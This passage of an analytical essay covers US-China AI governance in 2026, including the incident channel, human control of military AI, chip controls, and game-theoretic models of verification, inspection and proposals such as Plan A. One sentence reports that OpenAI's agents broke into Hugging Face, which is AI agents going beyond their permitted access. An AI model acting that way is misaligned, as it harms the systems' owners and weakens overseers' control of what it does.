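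In May 2026, around the time of Trump's state visit to Beijing, China confirmed that it would hold a new dialogue with the United States on AI governance. Both countries worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced written terms. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from China's State Council, with "AI" in place of "SI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind,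 so the talks aren't necessarily limited to machines that far exceed people.

The two governments differed even in how they described their agreement on the name. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* Neither government defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

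In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that their interests would "not always coincide", as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

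Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included that commitment. The leaders did put another military commitment in writing in Shenzhen, where they and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war "must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

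The United States and China seem to have reached no further AI agreement by early December, when Trump said that Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)).

### Why a warning is easier to promise than a limit

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an attack by the US government. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a Chinese expert has warned about this kind of mistake. A quick call from Washington could prevent such a mistake and make both countries safer.

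The call also harms the caller, which has to admit a failure and may reveal what its systems can do. Suppose each country has one serious incident, and a warning about either one is worth 8 to each country because it makes a clash less likely. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much a warning harms the country that sends it.

| Cost to the sender | T (receive a warning, send none) | R (both warn) | P (neither warns) | S (warn alone) | Result |
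|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 13 | 0 | 5 | Each warns whatever the other does |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 8 | −4 | 0 | −12 | Deadlock |

A warning channel can therefore fail even though it doesn't change the military balance. It works without enforcement only if the sender loses less from a warning than it gains, and the gain here is 8. Governments can reduce the loss by keeping warnings confidential and increase the gain by reserving the channel for dangerous incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats.

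A limit on development is harder to keep because breaking it gives a country a better chance of building AGI first. In the RAND game with a shared loss of 10, that better chance made cheating worth 6. Keeping the agreement confidential wouldn't remove this temptation and would make cheating easier.

The two countries have kept narrow channels going before. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. But a government can give up a useful channel to punish the other side for something else, as China did when it cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited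 Taiwan. The talks did not resume until 2024.

MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI dialogue to leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The expert quoted in AI Safety in China similarly calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers narrow areas where both sides clearly share the risk. This advice should help the talks survive. But if the talks avoid everything that affects who is ahead, their survival will be little evidence of whether the two countries could agree on a limit.

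Exchanging test methods is less straightforward than sending warnings. If the United States explains how it tests whether a model can attack computer networks, China is less likely to release something dangerous by mistake, which benefits both countries. But the explanation might reveal how capable the United States expects its next models to be. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

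### Keeping people in charge of weapons

Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, neither country would gain by breaking it. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that acts without it.

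Suppose a country gains 4 by handing a decision to AI while its rival keeps people in charge, and the rival loses 4. If both hand it over, neither gains an advantage from speed. Each country that hands it over also exposes both countries to an expected harm of m from accidents.

| Type of decision | m | T | R | P | S | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strike | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −5 | Hand it to AI, whatever the rival does |
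| Nuclear launch | 50 | −46 | 0 | −100 | −54 | Keep people in charge, whatever the rival does |

With these formulas, the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever m is below the advantage of 4. For nuclear weapons, it is reasonable to think that m is far above it. (A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might disagree, since it would put a higher value on automatic retaliation.)

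The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons fits this explanation. Biden and Xi agreed that people must control the decision to use them, and the White House included this in its written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, notes that Bessent described a wider range of military operations in 2026. It adds that China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems. On this evidence, the two governments put the promise in writing for nuclear weapons, where cheating would be foolish, but not for operations where cheating might give one side an advantage.

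Another possible explanation is that Xi agreed to less than Bessent reported. The White House had already claimed more agreement over the term "super intelligence" than Beijing confirmed. Bessent could also have been describing a shared attitude that neither side intended as a rule.

Even as Bessent described it, the understanding leaves plenty of room for interpretation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Human control could mean that a commander approves each strike, or that a commander approves a whole operation once and lets AI choose every target. The word "major" could also exclude the smaller, faster decisions for which militaries are most tempted to use AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports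 that in September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The United States could carry out those plans and still say that it was honouring the understanding.

Liao supports clear rules on which decisions humans must make, but says that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, the two militaries have little basis for estimating m, and could disagree about which decisions are too dangerous to hand over to AI.

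An unwritten understanding also depends heavily on the people who made it. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has about two years left in office. Jervis warned that no inspector can guarantee what the next government will want, and this problem is worse when that government takes over without a written agreement.

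### Why the United States refused to sign in Paris

About 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined. The declaration called for AI that was open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy, and put no limit on development. The American refusal is evidence against the idea that countries readily agree to anything that doesn't affect their relative position.

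Fear of falling behind can't be the whole reason, because signing would not have slowed American companies. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain gave a different reason, saying the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The Trump administration seems to see international rule-making as a drawback in itself. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the 2026 dialogue with China but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. An agreement between two countries with no institution to run it is therefore easier for this administration to accept than a similar one signed by 60 countries.

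China's signature in Paris is weak evidence that it wants restraint, since the declaration required so little. Both countries had also signed the Bletchley Park declaration in 2023, when Biden was president, and both continued to develop AI as before. Vague declarations are easy to keep, so signing one is little indication of how a government would treat a binding limit.

### Whether either government wants to slow down

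The American government has given two kinds of reason for not slowing down, and they imply different games. The first kind depends on China. In September Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026). In November he argued that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend the country against dangerous Chinese models. Someone with these views might accept a slowdown if China had to slow down too. These views are consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

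Trump's second reason is economic and does not depend on what China does. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said he would accept "reasonable" regulations but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. VOA quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good". If the harm of a slowdown to the United States outweighed the safety benefits, the government would refuse it even if China agreed to the same terms and kept them.

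In the RAND game with a shared cost of 10, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each country and mutual racing is worth 50. If a country also loses 12 in economic growth whenever it holds back, mutual restraint is worth only 48. A country that races while the other holds back still gets 66, but the one that holds back gets 22 instead of 34. Both countries now prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the game is a deadlock and better inspection would not help.

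Trump also said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He may prefer a few shared rules to none, but an unrestricted race to a strict limit on development. Small measures and a strict limit would then be different games, even for the same president. He had sounded less willing in September, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

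Congress may rank the outcomes differently. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. She is only one member, but her position shows that a country's payoffs can change with its government.

It is harder to tell how Beijing ranks them. In the Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings, Xi called for human control and cooperation on safety but did not offer to slow down. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative comes closest to giving a reason for refusing. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes attempts to obstruct others. A government with this view could see a cap as a way for the leading country to keep everyone else behind.

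### Is China racing to build AGI?

Washington would have much less reason to race if China were not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but there is some evidence that it is. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy-making body, said China should attach importance to developing AGI, though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Leading Chinese companies have been more explicit. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards the company's goal of superintelligence.

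China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, including the use of intelligent devices and agents in more than 70 per cent of relevant applications by 2027. This supports the suggestion by Abraham and colleagues that China cares more about using AI than about building the most advanced models. But widespread use also generates revenue and data that could later support a race to build such models.

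China's chip purchases are also hard to interpret. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it could buy under licence. A government desperate to reach AGI first should want every one it could get. But Bessent's explanation was that China was trying to build its own chip industry, which a government would also do if it expected a long race and didn't trust its rival to keep supplying it.

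Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism that the race story comes almost entirely from sources with American ties. A rival's claim can still be true, but these ties are a good reason to ask for Chinese evidence, especially when the people making the claim also want money, as Altman did in 2017, or fewer rules.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the army, and that Washington has wrongly come to see AI as a winner-take-all contest. The companies' civilian status is only partly reassuring, because an army can adopt civilian technology later. The essay is more persuasive on the danger of misperception. If Beijing believes that American companies are close to building AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't.

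People in China also talk about an AI race. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had called for AI talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead in that race. They pointed to China's AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. That is a race for influence and customers, which a country could win without building AGI. But an American official who heard only the word "race" could easily take it as confirmation that China was racing to build AGI.

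The evidence that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI is stronger than the evidence that the Chinese state is risking everything to get there first. This evidence doesn't show what Beijing would do if it thought an American company was about to succeed.

### How chip controls look from each capital

The Biden administration introduced broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, and the United States has revised them repeatedly since. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. By 2026 it was allowing China to buy the more powerful H200 under licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

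Washington sees the controls as a safeguard that slows a rival it considers dangerous without slowing American companies. Chips are also easier to restrict than ideas. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". The Cairo Review essay disputes how well the policy works, noting that the Chinese company DeepSeek produced advanced models despite the controls. It also reports that in May 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic said people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities, but that it might become a closer competitor with unlimited computing power. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Clark's point about computing power is plausible.

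The Chinese government sees the same controls as an attempt to hold China back. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November rules, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China can also retaliate by restricting mineral exports. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that suspension was due to expire in late November. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators generally agree that more American restrictions will only push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient.

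Oye's first condition for reciprocity was that governments agree on what counts as defection, but the United States and China don't agree on whether chip controls count. Washington treats them as separate from cooperation on AI safety, while Beijing can see each new restriction as a hostile move by the country asking it to cooperate.

The controls could also give China a reason to reject a limit it would otherwise accept. Suppose that in the RAND game the controls give the United States a 70 per cent chance of being first when both countries hold back. China's payoff from mutual restraint is then 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20, or 44. Suppose Beijing also believes that if both countries race, it can regain an even chance by building its own chips. With a shared cost of 10, racing is worth 50 to China, so it prefers the race. It would prefer restraint only if the shared cost were above 16.

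The United States could change this by allowing China more chips as part of the agreement. China would prefer mutual restraint once its chance of being first under the limit rose above 37.5 per cent. At that point the United States would get about 70 from the agreement, compared with 66 from racing even if it kept its whole lead. Both countries would then want the deal, though each could still gain 6 by secretly breaking it. The extra chips would also help China if the agreement collapsed, so the United States would give up some protection before it could be sure that China would restrain itself.

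## Proposals for an agreement with inspection

Inspectors can remove the gain from secretly breaking an agreement without changing AI itself. A nation that cheats gains only while its rival holds back, and the rival has no reason to keep holding back once it learns of the cheating.

In the RAND game with a shared cost of 10, a country gets 66 by racing alone, 60 if both hold back and 50 if both race. Let d be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat, and suppose the other country then starts racing immediately. The cheat gets 50 if the inspectors catch it and 66 if they don't, so on average it gets

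66(1 − d) + 50d = 66 − 16d

This falls below 60 once d exceeds 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. An agreement can therefore hold even if inspectors miss more than half of all violations.

But suppose the inspectors catch the cheat only after it has built up a lead worth 62. If the chance of detection is d, the cheat now gets 66 − 4d on average, which is still 62 when d = 1. Even certain detection would not deter cheating in this case, because a cheat does better than an honest country whether or not the inspectors catch it.

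| What a cheat gets if inspectors catch it | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 50 (the rival responds at once) | 37.5% |
| 55 | 55% |
| 58 | 75% |
| 62 | No chance is enough |

An agreement therefore depends on how soon inspectors find a violation as well as how likely they are to find it. A further penalty can make up for some delay. If sanctions reduce the payoff of the cheat in the last row by 20, to 42, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough. But the other country has to be willing to impose those sanctions after it has fallen behind.

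Inspectors can also accuse an innocent country, which can end an agreement that nobody has broken. If they do so 10 per cent of the time and each accusation starts a race, honest restraint is worth 59 instead of 60, and the chance of catching a real cheat has to be about 44 per cent to deter cheating.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme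 only in 1992.

The Soviet government may have cheated partly because it expected the Americans to cheat. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later emigrated, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed it. Inspectors could have shown them that the American weapons laboratories had shut down, which is the kind of assurance states need in a stag hunt.

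The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side sent inspectors to count the other's missiles, watch them being destroyed and permanently monitor the gates of one missile plant. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspection was only part of the reason for this success, because missiles are easier to find than vats of bacteria for weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut the cost of the arms race.

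The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American officials said Russia had begun to develop in the mid-2000s. Russia denied it. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspections, but five years of accusations did not make Russia give it up, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Washington also left because China had never joined and had built many missiles of the banned type. An AI agreement between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country caught up.

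### Why governments keep inspectors out

Despite its benefits, states seldom agree to inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state has to reveal enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it. When any inspection thorough enough to convince the rival could also help it attack, the states keep arming, even if both would prefer a deal.

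After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government could prove that Iraq had disarmed only by opening sites that also held secrets about its own security, and American intelligence did use the UN inspections to eavesdrop on it. In 2001, the United States weighed a similar risk and rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. It said the visits would expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats.

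Another invented example shows how the trade-off can rule out a deal. Suppose the chance of catching a cheat equals the share of a country's AI programme that it opens to inspectors. Openness also harms the country, whether or not it cheats, because it reveals details such as how a data centre gets its power or how the best model works. The agreement works only if each country opens at least 37.5 per cent of its programme. But a country will sign only if the harm from opening that much is less than 10, the amount by which it prefers mutual restraint to a race.

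| Cost of opening everything | Most a country will open | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 67% | Yes |
| 20 | 50% | Yes |
| 40 | 25% | No |

Two changes could make the last case workable. A harsher punishment would reduce the amount of inspection needed. If a cheat ended up with 30 instead of 50, inspectors would have to catch only one cheat in six, so catching 25 per cent would be more than enough. Better technology could let inspectors learn whether a country is complying without learning much else.

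How much technology can help depends on what inspectors are examining. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify some agreements and argues that research now could reduce both the cost and the security worries. But he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas, such as weapons. Inspecting a drone, for example, could reveal software that an enemy would want to see.

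### Plan A

The proposal *AI 2040: Plan A* relies on harsh punishment and deliberately makes each country's data centres easy for the other to destroy. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published it in July 2026 and called it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal bans rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, the countries first declare their computing power and pause all new training. After long negotiations, they resume training under a regime in which companies publish their algorithms. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, adds that both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities.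 In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems roughly match the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment.

To allow inspection, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records. They move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check it for tampering. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a country training a military AI on the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

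Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, defended that calculation in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. His team worked through a case in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric station. He argues that if this small project could reach superintelligence in two years, the companies' giant data centres could do it in a few months. He concludes that anyone who fears the hidden project should be even more afraid of continuing without a deal. This is a good argument for trying to slow down, but it doesn't show that the deal would hold. Alexander accepts that an agreement between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI.

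Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish the activity of their research data centres as it happens. If auditors visit only once a month, a cheat can get a month's head start, and a few auditors can be fooled or corrupted. Rival companies would have a strong incentive to study public records closely. Publication would lower the cheat's payoff in the detection game from 62 towards 50, but it would also give hidden projects the latest algorithms. This is partly why Plan A tries to make progress come from more chips rather than new ideas.

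The breakdown of an agreement becomes more dangerous as countries build more chips. Kokotajlo suggests that countries a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033. He proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. New chips could be designed to stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its rival's homeland.

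Whether a government would use this power depends on what it would lose. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat late, when its lead is worth 62 and leaves its rival with 38. If the rival destroys the cheat's new data centres and the cheat retaliates, they return to an even race, worth 50 to each before subtracting the economic damage.

| Economic damage to each | Rival's payoff if it destroys (38 if it does nothing) | What the cheat gets | Chance of detection needed |
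|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40, so it destroys | 40 | 23% |
| 15 | 35, so it does nothing | 62 | No chance is enough |

Kokotajlo expects the damage to grow as the economy comes to depend on AI. The threat will therefore become harder to believe unless the lead gained by cheating becomes more frightening at the same rate. He wants destruction to do enough damage that nobody resorts to it over a tariff, and he concedes that governments might hesitate if a breach was probably safe. Tom Davidson, another researcher, would instead limit new data centres and allow better algorithms. A country that broke that deal would have to spend time building before it could race at full speed, but algorithms that had already been discovered could not be taken back.

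*AI 2040* doesn't say how the governments would settle a disagreement before it led to destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that governments sign agreements to avoid this kind of bargaining. It adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous AI project might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and he invited better designs. He may be right, but false alarms do much more damage when the response is to destroy part of both economies.

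The monitoring could also compromise ordinary users' privacy. According to the same critique, inspectors' equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems to do, and the plan includes privacy rules but no way to make either government follow them.

Even with perfect inspection, the United States and China would still argue over who stays ahead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the United States is least likely to make. Kokotajlo's proposal lets the United States keep its advantage in computing power in return for giving up its lead in algorithms. He says negotiators could adjust the terms in either direction.

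Much of what the plan requires does not exist yet. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, and nobody has built the chips with remote switches or found host countries for the data centres. In a summary of the interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) estimate that the first round of equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Smuggling is also an obstacle, because a government that doesn't know where its own chips are cannot prove that it is complying. The team that proposed the plan sees a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

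### Chips that check how people use them

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, instead try to make inspection reveal less. They propose adding a second processor to each advanced AI chip, inside a casing that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. The processor could confirm that a company had followed an agreed rule, such as testing a large model before release, without the company having to hand over the model.

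One proposal covers two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips only report how they are used. Owners can run whatever they like, but other states expect proof that the owners have kept to the agreed limits. In the second, the chips enforce the limits themselves, for example by refusing to train a model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. Changing the rules requires the digital signatures of all or most of the member states.

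Both kinds still need on-site inspections. An international body would keep a register of the new chips, older AI chips without the extra processor, data centres, chip factories and some of the factories' machines, and would check all of them through random visits. It would also take about one in every 1,000 finished devices to examine closely. This sampling would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one chip from a doctored batch of 1,000, but less than a 10 per cent chance with a batch of 100. A small batch wouldn't be enough to train a leading model, though Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief might need only one doctored chip to copy a model out of the system.

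If a state breaks a reporting agreement, the others can stop complying at once. An agreement enforced through restrictions on chips is harder to leave, because a state would have to make new, unrestricted chips, and the others would have time to notice. But a state that secretly learned to unlock its chips could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted. It could also refuse to sign the update that would unlock theirs.

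To compare how stable these agreements would be, Aarne and Petrie set the value of keeping the agreement at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. Winning the race is worth U. If q is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and v is the first cheat's chance of winning, the agreement is stable when

U(1 − q)v < 1

The speed of detection affects v, which is close to 50 per cent if the rival can respond at once and higher if the cheater gets a head start.

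| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (q) | Agreement holds if the cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% |

Aarne and Petrie treat the second row as a reasonable case and think that quick detection could keep a cheating state's chance of winning well below 74 per cent. The third row shows how much this limit depends on their assumption that states value winning at only 1.5 times the status quo. They admit that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the second row falls to 68 per cent.

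Their paper contains a slip that matters for ambitious states. It says an agreement is stable, however likely the cheat is to win, once q exceeds 1/U. Their own inequality gives the correct threshold as 1 − 1/U. In the last row of the table, the agreement would be safe under the paper's rule because 40 per cent is more than a third. But a state that was sure to win the race by cheating would get 3 × 0.6, or 1.8, compared with 1 for keeping its word.

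They conclude that the reporting agreement is probably the more stable of the two, which is surprising because it is so easy to leave. Suppose U is 1.5 and q is 10 per cent. If rivals can respond immediately and a cheat's chance of winning is 60 per cent, cheating is worth 0.81. If the rivals' chips are still locked and the cheat's chance is 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.08. An enforced agreement would be more stable only if a few hours of rule-breaking could decide the race, which they think is unlikely at present. The enforced agreement's other advantage is that it avoids the risk of a reporting agreement collapsing overnight into a race on vast numbers of unrestricted chips.

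The same calculation applies to a country deciding whether to sign. A leading country with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse if it put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, and sign only if it put the risk above about 17 per cent. The lagging country could offer concessions to make signing worthwhile.

The chips would need a casing that can resist a government with plenty of time and money, and Aarne and Petrie expect that existing commercial designs would not be secure enough. Each country would also suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness, so Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one from each side, that shut the chip down if they disagree. Writing the rules is hard too, because a chip can measure the size of a computation but often can't detect how the result will be used. Millions of chips without the extra processor would also still be in use when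 the agreement began.

### Whether AGI falls in a "dead zone"

Chips can get round Coe and Vaynman's trade-off only if inspectors can check something about AI separately from a country's military and commercial secrets. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AGI badly. RAND commissioned their collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

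Vaynman returns to the problem there in a chapter with Tristan Volpe. As the editors summarise it, nuclear technology has a visible infrastructure and few ordinary uses, so inspectors can watch it without seeing much else. Civilian and military AI, however, are closely linked and often work identically. Inspectors checking either would have to look into both a country's armed forces and its economy, which puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

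Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved products and shut unapproved ones out of valuable markets. This could ease Jervis's security dilemma. But it wouldn't stop a race to AGI, because a company could build AGI as a civilian product and still give its country the first-mover advantage. A state could also leave the watermark off a system it wanted to hide.

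In the same collection, James Fearon considers how much an attacker could gain, which is the other half of the trade-off. He doubts that AGI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, partly because the defender can use decoys and the attacker can never rehearse a first strike. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state risks less by letting inspectors into its data centres, since even a rival that learned a great deal there could not safely invade it. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which gives the United States and China a common reason to control who gets the technology.

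His argument also suggests that a treaty should keep inspectors out of military networks. Decoys protect missiles only while the enemy doesn't know which ones are real, so opening those networks could weaken the deterrent that makes civilian inspection tolerable. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may keep inspectors out of its data centres too.
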